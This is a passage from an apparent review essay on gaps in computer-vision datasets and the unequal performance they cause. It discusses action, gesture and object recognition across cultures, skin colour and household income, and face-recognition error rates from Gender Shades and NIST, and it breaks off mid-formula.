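Video models are often fragile, meaning that small changes that should not matter can alter their output. To separate racial bias from fragility, the researchers would need to change something else that should not matter, such as the colour of a shirt, and calculate the divergence rate again. The change should affect about as many pixels as the change of skin, and by about as much. These made-up figures show how the comparison would work:

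| | Labels changed by skin | Labels changed by shirt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15% | 14% | The model is fragile |
| Model B | 15% | 3% | Skin has an effect of its own |

Băltărețu and colleagues report no control of this kind, but they may already have some of the clips they need for one. BEDLAM had too few motions for some actions, so they added clips by varying the clothing. If the same motion appears in two outfits as a result, comparing the labels for the two clips would give a rough first estimate without any new rendering.

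The divergence rate does not show the direction of the changes. It counts a cartwheel classified as capoeira only in darker skin the same as one classified as capoeira only in lighter skin. Fragility alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, whereas a learned association between dark skin and capoeira would produce many more of the first kind. Ten cartwheel motions are too few to distinguish these explanations, but the method would work with several hundred.

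Without these checks, the audit shows only that altering skin colour alone can change a model's label. That is a fault in any system meant to recognise movement, but it is not yet good evidence that the models treat darker-skinned people worse.

### A Ghanaian game

A model with a fixed list of labels has to assign one of them to every clip, even if none fits. Ampe is a traditional Ghanaian game in which two players face each other, jump and clap, and land with one leg extended. A model limited to the labels of Kinetics-400 would have to classify the game as something else, perhaps jumpstyle dancing.

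Biney and Aboah argue that filming in Ghana does not by itself fix such a gap, since a clip of someone in Accra drinking water adds a Ghanaian to the dataset but not a Ghanaian activity. They think that makers of culturally specific datasets can instead start with activities whose structure and meaning come from the place. This distinction is useful, and counting the countries in a dataset would miss it. Generic clips still have value, though, because a system that has to recognise drinking in Accra needs training footage of the cups and rooms that people use there.

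Ampe-DB has 637 clips of 15 players, about 19 and a half minutes of video in total. Each clip is labelled left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right. Biney and Aboah compared two ways of recognising these labels, one using features that a model trained on Kinetics-400 extracted from ordinary video, and the other using only the positions of the players' joints. They scored both with macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and counts each label equally, however common it is.

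| Test clips | Ordinary video | Joint positions |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed split, with no copies of training clips | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| Pairs of players missing from the training clips | 0.418 | 0.811 |
| Players missing from the training clips | 0.384 | 0.839 |

On the fixed split, the two methods look equally good, but with unfamiliar players the video method loses more than half its score. Ordinary video shows clothes, bodies, lighting and backgrounds, and some of these may have helped the model predict labels for players it had already seen. Biney and Aboah say they did not isolate the cause. They also kept the Kinetics features fixed, so a video model retrained on ampe might do better. The test with new players covers only six people, because the other nine did not have clips with all four labels. Still, the gap is large, and a benchmark with only the fixed split would not have shown it.

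The dataset reduces ampe to the positions of the players' legs, and it records those incompletely. A "left-right" label means that one player put out the left leg and the other the right, but Biney and Aboah could not confirm which player did which. Under the rule they use, the outcome depends on whether the legs match, and they trained their models to predict only that. With unfamiliar pairs of players, the joint-position model recognised about 84% of the exchanges where the legs matched but only 48% of those where they differed. Ampe is a rhythmic game, but the models do not use the sound in the recordings. Biney and Aboah note that the game's rules and style vary between communities and that their dataset should not stand for every version.

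### Gestures that go with English words

People gesture as they talk, often without noticing, and these gestures are less closely tied to the words spoken than an action such as jumping is to its label. *Recognizing Co-Speech Gestures in-the-Wild* (Hegde, Prajwal and Zisserman, 2026) introduces GRW, a dataset of about 140,000 clips of more than 37,000 speakers. In about 17,000 of the clips, the speaker's hands depict the word being spoken, for example by tracing a circle at the word "circle". In the rest, the speaker says one of the words chosen for the dataset without making such a gesture.

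The videos are all in English and come from lectures, talk shows and interviews on YouTube. Hegde and colleagues acknowledge that many of the speakers may share cultural norms and that people may gesture differently in private. The way they chose the words narrows the dataset further. They asked Gemini, Google's language model, to score common English words from 1 to 5 for how likely speakers are to act them out. They then checked the top-scoring words by hand and kept 200, of which 155 are in the final dataset. Their instructions to Gemini included the example of moving the hands forward to represent the future, but speakers of a language that places the future behind them might move their hands backward.

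Five annotators then judged each clip, with instructions to accept a gesture only if it clearly depicted the word and would be recognisable even with the sound off. This keeps doubtful cases out, but an annotator who doesn't know a gesture will probably reject it. The clip then becomes an example of a hand movement that carries no meaning, and a model trained on such examples learns to ignore the gesture. If researchers extended the dataset to other languages with the same annotators, they could label many of the gestures they had set out to collect as meaningless.

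Even English speakers use different movements for the same word. Some people draw a spiral with one hand and others with two, vertically or horizontally. For "zoom", speakers spread their palms, open their fingers or move their hands apart. Speakers gestured in about 68% of the clips for "bye" but only 1% of those for "look". In clips with a gesture, the best model picked the right word out of 100 only 18% of the time. This is far above the 1% expected from chance and better than Gemini 3.5's 14%, but it shows that the hands convey little of a word without the voice. It would therefore be rash to assume that such gestures have fixed meanings that can be read from video.

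### The same gesture in another country

Some gestures, which researchers call emblems, work more like words. They include the thumbs-up, crossed fingers and the OK sign. *Survey on Hand Gesture Recognition from Visual Input* (Linardakis, Varlamis and Papadopoulos, 2025) describes hand gestures as "culturally and contextually universal" and gives the thumbs-up as an example of a signal that everyone understands. But according to a table in the same survey, an earlier review listed cross-cultural gestures among the field's persistent challenges.

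The assumption does little harm when a designer decides what a gesture means. Jester, a dataset of 1,376 people making 27 gestures, covers gestures for controlling devices, and users can learn that a swipe turns the page. The assumption is riskier when a system has to interpret or recommend gestures that people use with one another.

Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gesture*, tested this second use with MC-SIGNS, a dataset of 288 pairs of a gesture and a country, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. The researchers took 181 pairs from travel advice, etiquette guides and anthropological studies, which mostly record where a gesture offends. They added 43 pairs for the United States and Canada and 64 that language models had suggested, mainly to find places where a gesture that offends Americans is acceptable.

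They then recruited 268 annotators from 51 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and aimed to get five ratings for each pair. Annotators judged whether other people in the country might take offence, not whether they would themselves. The researchers counted a gesture as offensive if at least three annotators called it rude, offensive or hateful, or if at least one called it hateful. In Turkey, all five annotators rated the OK sign hateful because of its homophobic meaning. Crossed fingers, which Americans use to wish for luck, can be obscene in Vietnam, particularly to women.

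In the first test, the researchers named a country and either named or showed a gesture. Image generators passed if they refused to draw an offensive gesture, and language and vision-language models passed if they classified it as offensive. The table gives results for four of the models:

| Model | Offensive gestures refused or flagged | Acceptable gestures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (image generator) | 10.7% | at least 93% |
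| Imagen 3 (image generator) | 47.7% | 70% |
| GPT-4o (vision-language model) | 87% | 42% |
| Gemma 2B (language model) | 99% | 1% |

The two columns have to be read together because Gemma 2B caught nearly every offensive gesture by calling almost everything offensive, which requires no knowledge of any country. DALL-E 3 drew nearly everything. It did worse when the prompt described a scene, such as a man crossing his fingers at a women's community gathering in Vietnam, and its refusals fell to 4.5%.

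Refusal is also a debatable standard for judging an image generator. A Vietnamese teacher might want a picture of crossed fingers for a lesson on gestures tourists should avoid. The low threshold for "hateful" increases the number of gestures a model is supposed to refuse, although Yerukola and colleagues report similar results when they counted a gesture as offensive only if all five annotators did.

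The second test is better evidence that the models default to American gestures. Each prompt described a gesture by its purpose, such as wishing someone luck in Vietnam, and a model made an error if it produced the American gesture for a country where that gesture is offensive. DALL-E 3 did this 84.1% of the time and Imagen 3 did it 60.5% of the time. Among the language models, GPT-4 had an error rate of 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B had one of 69.0%.

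Vision-language models had an easier task, which was to judge from a photograph of the gesture whether a person could use it for that purpose. GPT-4o was wrong 82.8% of the time and Phi-3 Vision 12.9%. If the right answer was always no, as the description of the test implies, part of this difference may come from how often each model answers yes regardless of the gesture. Phi-3 Vision could have scored well by usually answering no, even if its training had taught it nothing about Vietnam.

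In a third comparison, Imagen 3 refused to generate about two-thirds of the gestures that offend only in the United States and between a quarter and a third of those that offend only elsewhere.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The dataset is also limited because Yerukola and colleagues recruited annotators by region, so the person judging a gesture in Vietnam could be from another country in South-East Asia. Everyone answered in English, five people can't represent a country, and the meanings of gestures change over time. Even so, the ratings would have to be very wrong for hand gestures to be universal.

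### Can the purpose of a gesture be universal?

Lin and colleagues accept that the meaning of a thumbs-up varies from place to place. Their claim is about something more general, which they call the function of a movement. They use five functions that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen described in 1969:

| Function | What it does | Actions in DUET |
|---|---|---|
| Emblem | Conveys a specific learned message | Thumbs up, waving, waving someone in |
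| Illustrator | Accompanies speech and makes it clearer | Pointing, showing measurements |
| Regulator | Manages the flow of a conversation | Nodding, drawing circles in the air, holding palms out |
| Adaptor | Relieves tension, often unconsciously | Scratching hair |
| Affect display | Shows emotion | Laughing, crossing arms, hugging |

Lin and colleagues' participants came from East Asia, South Asia, the Middle East, Europe, North America and South America, and performed each action in their own way. Some kept a greater distance from their partner, and some used larger movements. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict the function from joint movements. They report strong results despite these differences and conclude that the functions are "sufficiently universal to be computationally distinguished".

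In three runs with all twelve actions, Lin and colleagues' model named the right function 55%, 46% and 46% of the time. Always guessing "emblem" would have been right about 25% of the time, so the model learned something, but it was wrong in about half the cases. Lin and colleagues tested it on two sets of recordings, which show at most four people, too few to represent the six regions, let alone the world. They also emphasise a correlation of 0.91 between the accuracy of the model's first stage, which learns to recognise actions, and that of its second stage, which learns to recognise functions. This means that the second stage does better when the first does, which one would expect whether or not the functions are universal.

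DUET's labelling is a bigger obstacle, because its makers assigned one function to each action in advance and didn't ask participants what the movements meant to them. A model could therefore do well by recognising the action and learning which function goes with it. Researchers could test the claim by leaving waving out of the training clips and checking whether the model still classified it as an emblem, or by asking people in several countries to sort the clips by function.

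Staging is a particular problem for movements that are supposed to reveal a state of mind. Lin and colleagues write that people may scratch their heads when they are nervous or uncertain, but the people in DUET did so because the researchers had asked them to, forty times in a row. A model trained on these clips can learn what scratching looks like but not when it is a sign of nervousness. Lin and colleagues do say that such cues are only correlated with states of mind.

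If the functions do turn out to be universal, that would not contradict MC-SIGNS, because a thumbs-up can be an emblem in both Pittsburgh and Athens and still have opposite meanings. Whether this difference matters depends on the use. Lin and colleagues hope to help planners measure whether parks and libraries bring people together, and they treat emblems as brief acknowledgements that help to form ties between strangers. A system that counted emblems without knowing their local meaning would count insults as acknowledgements.

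### Sign languages, left hands and impaired movement

Engineers often place sign-language recognition under hand-gesture recognition, as Linardakis and colleagues do in their survey. They define gesture classification as matching a series of images to one item on a fixed list of labels. This definition suits a command such as "swipe left" much better than a language with its own grammar. They also note that facial expressions carry grammatical nuances in signing, so a system that tracks only the hands will miss part of the sentence.

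GRW distinguishes more clearly between signs and gestures. It notes that signs are the main channel of communication in a sign language, whereas gestures that go with speech are optional and vary a great deal, so methods for one don't transfer directly to the other. Even so, its model processes each clip with SHuBERT, a network that other researchers trained on videos of American Sign Language, because SHuBERT is good at picking out hand shapes. The model leaves out the facial features that SHuBERT can also use. Signers' videos have thus helped to build a tool for recognising speakers' gestures, with no evident benefit to the signers. MC-SIGNS, by contrast, leaves out sign-language meanings, so a hand shape that it lists as obscene could be an ordinary word to someone who signs.

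Handedness can also change what a movement is taken to mean. One of the 25 "gestures" in MC-SIGNS is using the left hand. A warning that this causes offence in a particular country could help a visitor, but a system that flagged it on camera would also flag left-handed people, and anyone who cannot use their right hand, for ordinary actions such as handing over a cup of tea.

Like the fall detectors trained on healthy actors, gesture datasets for medical use may leave out people who have the condition. Amprimo, Ancilotto and colleagues (2025), in *EHWGesture*, recorded five tasks that doctors use to assess Parkinson's disease, including tapping finger and thumb together and opening and closing the hand. All 25 volunteers were healthy, though they performed every task with each hand, so the dataset covers both sides equally. To imitate the slowness that is a hallmark of Parkinson's, the researchers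 had volunteers follow a metronome in three of the tasks, at 75, 115 or 145 beats per minute, labelled slow, normal and fast. They discarded and repeated any recording in which a volunteer strayed too far from the beat.

A steady, slow tap from a healthy hand is a poor substitute for a patient's movement, which may falter or become smaller as it goes on. By discarding uneven attempts, the researchers removed some of the irregularity a doctor would look for. In the fifth task, the volunteer holds out an arm so that a doctor can check it for tremor, which healthy volunteers would not be expected to have.

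Amprimo and colleagues say that data from patients is crucial for studying the disease, and offer their dataset as a way to train the early stages of a system, such as finding the hand and recognising the task. That is a reasonable use, since a finger tap is recognisable at any speed. But the labels "slow", "normal" and "fast" would not work as grades of illness, because the people recorded were healthy and were following a metronome. Amprimo and colleagues also mention PD4T, a dataset of 30 people with Parkinson's, but it has only two kinds of hand gesture.

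## Which homes, streets and objects are pictured

The same word, such as "soap", "stove" or "wedding", often refers to things that look different from place to place and between rich and poor homes. A dataset has an environmental gap when it shows only some of these versions, and a model trained on it may then fail to recognize the others.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), all at Facebook, tested six recognition systems on a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home. All six misidentified it as food, with labels including cheese, a burger, spam and turmeric. For soap in a British home, the labels included "sink", "bathroom accessory" and "soap dispenser".

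### Where the pictures come from

Most pictures in large datasets have no record of where they were taken, so researchers have to infer the location. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and nearby text to estimate the country for about two million of the nine million pictures in Open Images, and for a smaller share of those in ImageNet. About 32% of the Open Images sample and 45% of the ImageNet sample came from the United States. China and India, which have over a third of the world's people, together supplied about 3% of each sample.

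Later estimates are similar. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, the paper that introduced FHIBE, compare their benchmark with several others, including COCO, MIAP and FACET. They took the figures for these three from *Segment Anything* (2023). In that paper, however, the columns that Xiang and colleagues call MIAP and FACET describe two larger collections, Open Images and SA-1B. MIAP is a set of extra labels for people in Open Images. The table uses the original names:

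| Share of images | COCO | Open Images ("MIAP") | SA-1B ("FACET") |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 48.3% | 42.8% | 7.7% |
| Europe | 34.2% | 36.2% | 49.8% |
| Asia and Oceania | 11.4% | 14.3% | 36.2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Africa | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| High-income countries | 89.1% | 87.5% | 54.0% |
| Middle-income countries | 10.5% | 12.0% | 45.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

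Africa has about 19% of the world's population, so its coverage ratio in COCO is 3.0 ÷ 19, or about 0.16.

The COCO figures cover only the 24% of its training pictures for which Flickr could supply a location, and people who share their location may differ from those who don't. SA-1B's pictures were licensed from a company that works directly with photographers, rather than taken from Flickr, and their countries were estimated from captions. The change of source cut North America's share to less than a sixth of what it was in COCO, but Africa's stayed at about 3%.

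Image-text datasets are far larger, but their geographic mix is no more even. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied the English part of Re-LAION (a revised version of LAION), DataComp and Conceptual Captions. They sampled captions that mentioned any of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags. A language model extracted any place names, looked them up in a geographical database and assigned a country. This step was needed because a name like "Cambridge" could refer to a place in England or Massachusetts. A classifier then removed pictures that did not show the thing mentioned. On 5,000 captions that the researchers had labelled by hand, about nine in ten of the countries the language model assigned were correct.

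Among pictures whose captions name a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). The shares across all pictures could be even more lopsided, because a family in Ohio may post a picture of "our new house" without mentioning Ohio, while a tourist in Kenya will probably mention Kenya.

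Caption language explains part of the pattern. Basu and colleagues found that South America's share was 26.4% for Re-LAION's Spanish captions. Keeping only English captions, a common way to clean a dataset, therefore discards many of the pictures from South America.

### Early tests in Hyderabad and on Dollar Street

Shankar and colleagues also tested whether the mix of countries affected trained models. They asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched particular labels and showed a community they belonged to. One label was "bridegroom", which is also an ImageNet category. A model trained on ImageNet often labelled the Hyderabad bridegrooms "chain mail", and sometimes "academic gown" or "vestment".

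When the researchers mapped which parts of each picture had most influenced its label, the maps highlighted the face in every case they checked, even though the labels themselves suggest that the clothes confused the model. The test may also understate the problem, because search engines rely partly on image classifiers and may never have returned the pictures that classifiers handle worst.

DeVries and colleagues avoided web searches by using Dollar Street, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes. Anna Rosling Rönnlund invented it at Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, to show what everyday life looks like at different incomes. Photographers work from a common list of topics, such as beds, toothbrushes and stoves. According to *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022), they also ask each household about its income, its size, how much of its budget goes on food and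 how much food it produces. The Dollar Street team uses the answers to estimate monthly consumption, which reflects a family's living standard better than income does because families can save or borrow. The team also adjusts the estimates for local prices. Researchers usually call these estimates incomes.

Dollar Street is especially useful because researchers know each household's living standard as well as its country, so they can compare a poor family's toothbrush with a rich family's. But the lighting, angle and room vary from picture to picture, and the homes are not a random sample. The version released for research has 4,704 pictures from India and 45 from Canada. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024) used at most ten pictures from each country to stop a few countries from dominating. Xiang and colleagues add that the families gave consent, but AI development was not a stated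 purpose of the collection.

DeVries and colleagues tested the February 2019 versions of commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, along with one model trained on public data. They used 20,455 Dollar Street pictures in 117 categories. Each system produced five predictions per picture, and annotators in the United States decided whether any prediction fitted the picture's label.

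Accuracy was about 10% lower for pictures from households living on less than $50 a month than for those from households living on more than $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for pictures from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for pictures from the United States. All six systems showed the same pattern, and the researchers found similar differences between countries when they tested Facebook's own system. A mistake by a single company is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps. Similar training data could explain them, but so could a flaw in the test, since all the systems were given the same pictures and scored against the same labels.

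### What GeoDE controls for

*GeoDE* standardizes more of the photography. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people, through the data company Appen, to photograph objects around them. The dataset has 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, spread roughly evenly over six regions. The instructions asked for a new, well-lit photograph of a single unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the frame. Each picture cost $1.08, far more than scraping one from the web.

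Commissioning pictures also removes a bias of the web, where people tend to post what is new or attractive. The stoves in GeoDE, for example, look more used than those in ImageNet. But Ramaswamy and colleagues chose objects for GeoDE that they expected to vary between regions, so the differences they found are probably larger than they would be for a random list of objects.

They tested the vision-language model CLIP. They also trained two simpler classifiers, one on ImageNet pictures alone and the other on the same number of pictures, mostly from GeoDE:

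| Region | CLIP | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet and GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 85.8% | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| Central and South America | 84.4% | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| West Asia | 84.0% | 69.4% | 88.2% |
| South-East Asia | 81.9% | 67.3% | 86.5% |
| East Asia | 79.9% | 63.3% | 86.4% |
| Africa | 78.7% | 62.7% | 86.7% |

Training on GeoDE roughly halved the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa, from 7.2 to 3.3 points. Accuracy in Europe itself rose by 20 points, so most of the improvement probably came from learning what GeoDE's photographs look like, and a smaller part from learning how objects differ between regions. But average accuracy also rose on Dollar Street, from 60% to 69% on the categories that overlap with GeoDE's.

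GeoDE does not record household income, and it probably misses the poorest homes. Participants needed a phone that could run Appen's app, and most of the African pictures came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, none of which is among the continent's poorest countries. GeoDE's object definitions narrowed the range further. Workers at first sent too few pictures of stoves, so the researchers clarified that a stove was any electric, gas or induction cooking surface, which excludes charcoal stoves and open fires.

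### Results since 2025

Newer models do much better on GeoDE, but Dollar Street remains difficult. The largest version of Google's vision-language model SigLIP 2 gets 95.7% of GeoDE's pictures right and 57.2% of Dollar Street's, according to *SigLIP 2* (2025). CLIP averaged 82.8% on GeoDE two years earlier. The higher average leaves less room for large regional differences, but it doesn't show how the remaining errors are distributed.

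The accuracy gap between rich and poor homes has barely changed. On Dollar Street, the original SigLIP models were 30 to 32 percentage points more accurate at the best-served income level than at the worst-served. For SigLIP 2, the gap was 28 to 31 points. These results can't be compared with the much smaller gaps from 2019, because DeVries and colleagues gave each system five guesses and let people judge whether a guess was close enough.

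*DINOv3* (2025) reports similar results for a model that Meta trained on unlabeled images. The model was about as accurate for the middle-income group as for the high-income group, but 23% less accurate for the low-income group. The relative difference in accuracy between Europe and Africa was just over 14%, down from more than 17% for DINOv2.

More data has helped less than its makers hoped, at least with naming objects. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models at Google DeepMind on one billion, ten billion and 100 billion image-text pairs. They kept the amount of computing the same by repeating the smaller datasets. The table shows error rates for their largest model:

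| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: name the object | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| GeoDE: name the object | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Dollar Street: name the object | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Dollar Street: say where the picture was taken | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the step from ten to 100 billion pairs does little for standard, Western-centred benchmarks but gives substantial gains in "cultural diversity". On Dollar Street, most of that gain is in guessing where a picture comes from, such as placing a kitchen in Burundi, rather than in recognising the objects in it. Errors in naming Dollar Street's objects fell by only 1.2 points in that step, and by 2.6 points over the whole hundredfold increase. ImageNet errors fell by 4.7 points over the same range, so the improvement on the standard benchmark only partly carried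 over to Dollar Street. However, Wang and colleagues report that the largest dataset reduced differences in error between groups.

Developers often use CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption, then discard the low scorers. One study found that this filter removed a disproportionate number of pictures from less familiar cultural settings, even when the researchers started with 100 billion pairs. Because the filter relies on an older model, it will tend to keep what that model already recognises.

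Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, offer another way to judge whether ImageNet results carry over. For 27 models trained on ImageNet, they measured how consistently each responded to different pictures of the same category. Consistency on ImageNet closely predicted the models' ranking on Dollar Street. The correlation was still 0.80 after they controlled for ImageNet accuracy, so accuracy alone is an incomplete guide to how a model will do on Dollar Street. Models can also keep the same ranking while all of them do worse on poor homes than on rich ones.

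Developers mainly use SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 as components of other products. Their results are a reason to test the large commercial assistants of 2026 by household income, but they don't show how those assistants would perform.

### Objects, photographs or labels?

A model can fail on a picture from a poor home because the kind of object shown was rare in the training data. It can also fail because an ordinary object appears in an unusual scene or photograph, such as a toothbrush in a home with no bathroom or a pot in a dark kitchen. The English label may also fit the picture poorly, which is a mistake in the test.

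Labels are a serious problem in Dollar Street because many don't name the object pictured. DeVries and colleagues noticed that some pictures labelled "refrigerators" from poorer homes show pots and pans that people use to keep things cool. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used AI models to identify the object in every picture in the collection and compare it with the label, and corrected 1,458 of the object names by hand. On average, 38% of the pictures in a category did not match its label. One picture labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal, which a family in Malawi uses to clean their teeth, so a model that answers "charcoal" identifies the object correctly but misses what it is used for.

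Poor labels could produce a large difference between rich and poor homes without any fault in the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model correctly names 90% of objects in every home. If 5% of the labels are wrong in rich homes and 40% in poor ones, and the model never scores on a wrong label, the results are:

rich homes: 90% × 95% = 85.5%
poor homes: 90% × 60% = 54%

The difference is 31.5 points, about the same as SigLIP's. To find out how much of the real difference arises this way, researchers would need the share of wrong labels at each income level, not just the average.

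Nwatu and colleagues tested the effect of labels by replacing each one with a description of what the object does, so that "bed" became "object that provides a place to sleep". They then used CLIP to find the matching pictures. The gap between richer and poorer homes in the share of correct pictures found fell by a median of 6 percentage points with CLIP and 11 with SigLIP 2. The pictures and the models stayed the same, so only the wording can explain the change.

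However, CLIP found fewer of the right pictures with the new descriptions. For example, it returned dishes and cutlery when asked for an object that cleans dishes. A difference between groups can shrink simply because the better-off group's results get worse. Combining the label and description, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", gave a more convincing result. With this wording, CLIP found many more of the right pictures from poorer homes and only slightly fewer from richer ones.

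GeoDE is better evidence on photo quality because its instructions required good light and a clear view. CLIP was still seven points less accurate for Africa than for Europe. For 21 of the 40 objects, accuracy varied between regions by more than chance would explain, even after a strict correction for 40 comparisons. The differences depended heavily on the object. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia, and 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and South-East Asia. If poorer photographs alone explained these differences, they should be more similar across objects.

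Training experiments support the same conclusion. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced some ImageNet pictures with GeoDE pictures from one region at a time. Accuracy rose more on pictures from that region than on pictures from Europe, where the gain presumably came from the model learning the style of the photographs. The extra gain must come from something particular to the region, such as its objects or their surroundings.

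Separating objects from their surroundings is harder. GeoDE's pictures show stoves in their own kitchens, and a model might rely on the kitchen much as action-recognition models rely on a golf course. Researchers could cut the stoves out and paste them into other kitchens. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators instead compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same kind of object and recorded how they differed, for example in pose, size, style or whether something blocked the view. Researchers can use these notes to check whether models still do worse on pictures from poor homes when nothing blocks the view.

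On present evidence, labels account for a good part of the income difference on Dollar Street, and unfamiliar objects or settings account for much of the regional difference on GeoDE. Some objects are also missing from datasets' category lists. Nwatu and colleagues searched the lists of seven well-known datasets for the 100 rarest objects in their version of Dollar Street, such as the calabash. COCO includes two of them, the 1,000-category ImageNet includes eight, and Open Images includes 61, while 34 appear in none of the seven.

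### Rich and poor homes in the same country

Most of these comparisons use countries, which are a crude measure of how people live. *Segment Anything* assigned each picture the World Bank income level of its country, so a mansion in Lagos counts as middle-income and a homeless encampment in Los Angeles as high-income. Country totals can also mislead as a measure of poverty. In Xiang and colleagues' own dataset, FHIBE, 44.7% of images come from Africa but only 0.3% come from low-income countries.

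DeVries and colleagues also repeated their test on the 2,221 Dollar Street pictures from India alone. Accuracy still tended to rise with household income, so differences between countries don't fully explain the pattern. This result is less precise than the worldwide one because it relies on about 200 pictures at each income level.

A dataset's street scenes can cover a single city unevenly. *REVISE* (2020) examines the New York part of BDD100K, a driving dataset made from videos that drivers uploaded. The researchers sorted the city's postal districts into ten groups by average income. The two richest groups had far more pictures per square mile than the rest, and the difference was still large per resident. Pictures from richer districts were also more likely to show pedestrians and cyclists. A coverage ratio for the United States, or even for New York, would not show these differences.

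Income does not fully substitute for country either. In the GeoDE test, CLIP did worse on pictures from East Asia, mostly China, Japan and South Korea, than on pictures from a region represented mostly by Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Japan and South Korea are considerably richer than any of those three Latin American countries. A well-off family in Osaka may own an expensive stove that looks nothing like the ones in a model's training data.

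## Whether gaps in the data cause unequal performance

Models name fewer objects correctly in poor homes, and they misplace the joints of people who use wheelchairs or prostheses. Critics usually blame such differences on gaps in the training data, and warn that people will be hurt. Their argument has four premises:

1. The training data contains few examples of a group.
2. A model trained on few examples of a group makes more errors on it.
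3. The errors survive into products that people use.
4. The errors harm members of the group.

Gaps in a dataset do not necessarily lead to harm. A model may perform well on people who rarely appear in its training data, a company may fix the errors before release, and some errors do little harm, such as when a phone needs a second try to unlock.

Researchers have documented the shortage of examples for many groups. Two experiments showed that adding examples reduces errors. Huang and colleagues added synthetic wheelchair users to the training data, and Ramaswamy and colleagues added photographs of objects from particular regions. Neither experiment tested whether the errors carried over into a product. Face recognition allows a test of the full link from missing data to errors in use, because police forces and shops already use it and researchers have measured its errors for years.

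### What Gender Shades measured

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, the audit that made the argument famous. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. The face collections in common use showed mostly light-skinned people, so they built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These were the error rates:

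| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The audit could not show what caused this large disparity. All three products were closed, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the training data, or change it and measure again. Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, so the simplest explanation, a general shortage of dark-skinned faces, can't account for its errors on darker women, though a shortage of dark-skinned women in particular might.

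Microsoft came closest to testing whether changing the training data alone would reduce unequal performance. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 review by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the company greatly improved its results for Black women by balancing its training data. This supports the critics, but the company did the work privately, and outsiders could not check whether it had changed anything else.

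Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from face recognition, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face-recognition service in 2018 and found that it matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs of other people. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. The dispute that followed was about how the test was set up, not about training data. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, when the manual recommended 99% for police work. It added that even an unbiased system would falsely match people of colour more often if the police photographs showed mostly people of colour. The ACLU replied that a dangerous default setting was itself a problem.

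### NIST's tests of face recognition

A face-recognition model turns each face into a list of numbers and computes how similar two lists are. If the similarity score is above a chosen threshold, the system declares a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of one person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

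The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that companies submit, using large collections of photographs that it keeps private. In 2019 NIST reported that most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups. The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST's results from March 2025 and found small differences between groups in false negatives and very large ones in false positives. Among the ten best algorithms, the average false-positive rate was:

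- about 23 times as high for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe
- 4.6 times as high for women as for men
- 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35

The best algorithm's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rates were about one in 50 and one in 15,000, respectively.

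These ratios come from a demanding test. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the web page that presents the results, explains that each comparison pairs two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two such people are more likely to look alike than two chosen at random. The most extreme ratios are also the least reliable, because NIST has fewer photographs of narrowly defined groups. If an official files one person's photographs under two names, a correct match counts as a false positive, and such clerical mistakes may be more common in some countries' records. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a leading face-recognition company, told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. Klare has a commercial interest in a low figure, but may have seen more real searches than NIST.

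A difference in false-positive rates matters more when police search a large database, because every stored face is another chance of a false match. If each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match, then for *n* comparisons:

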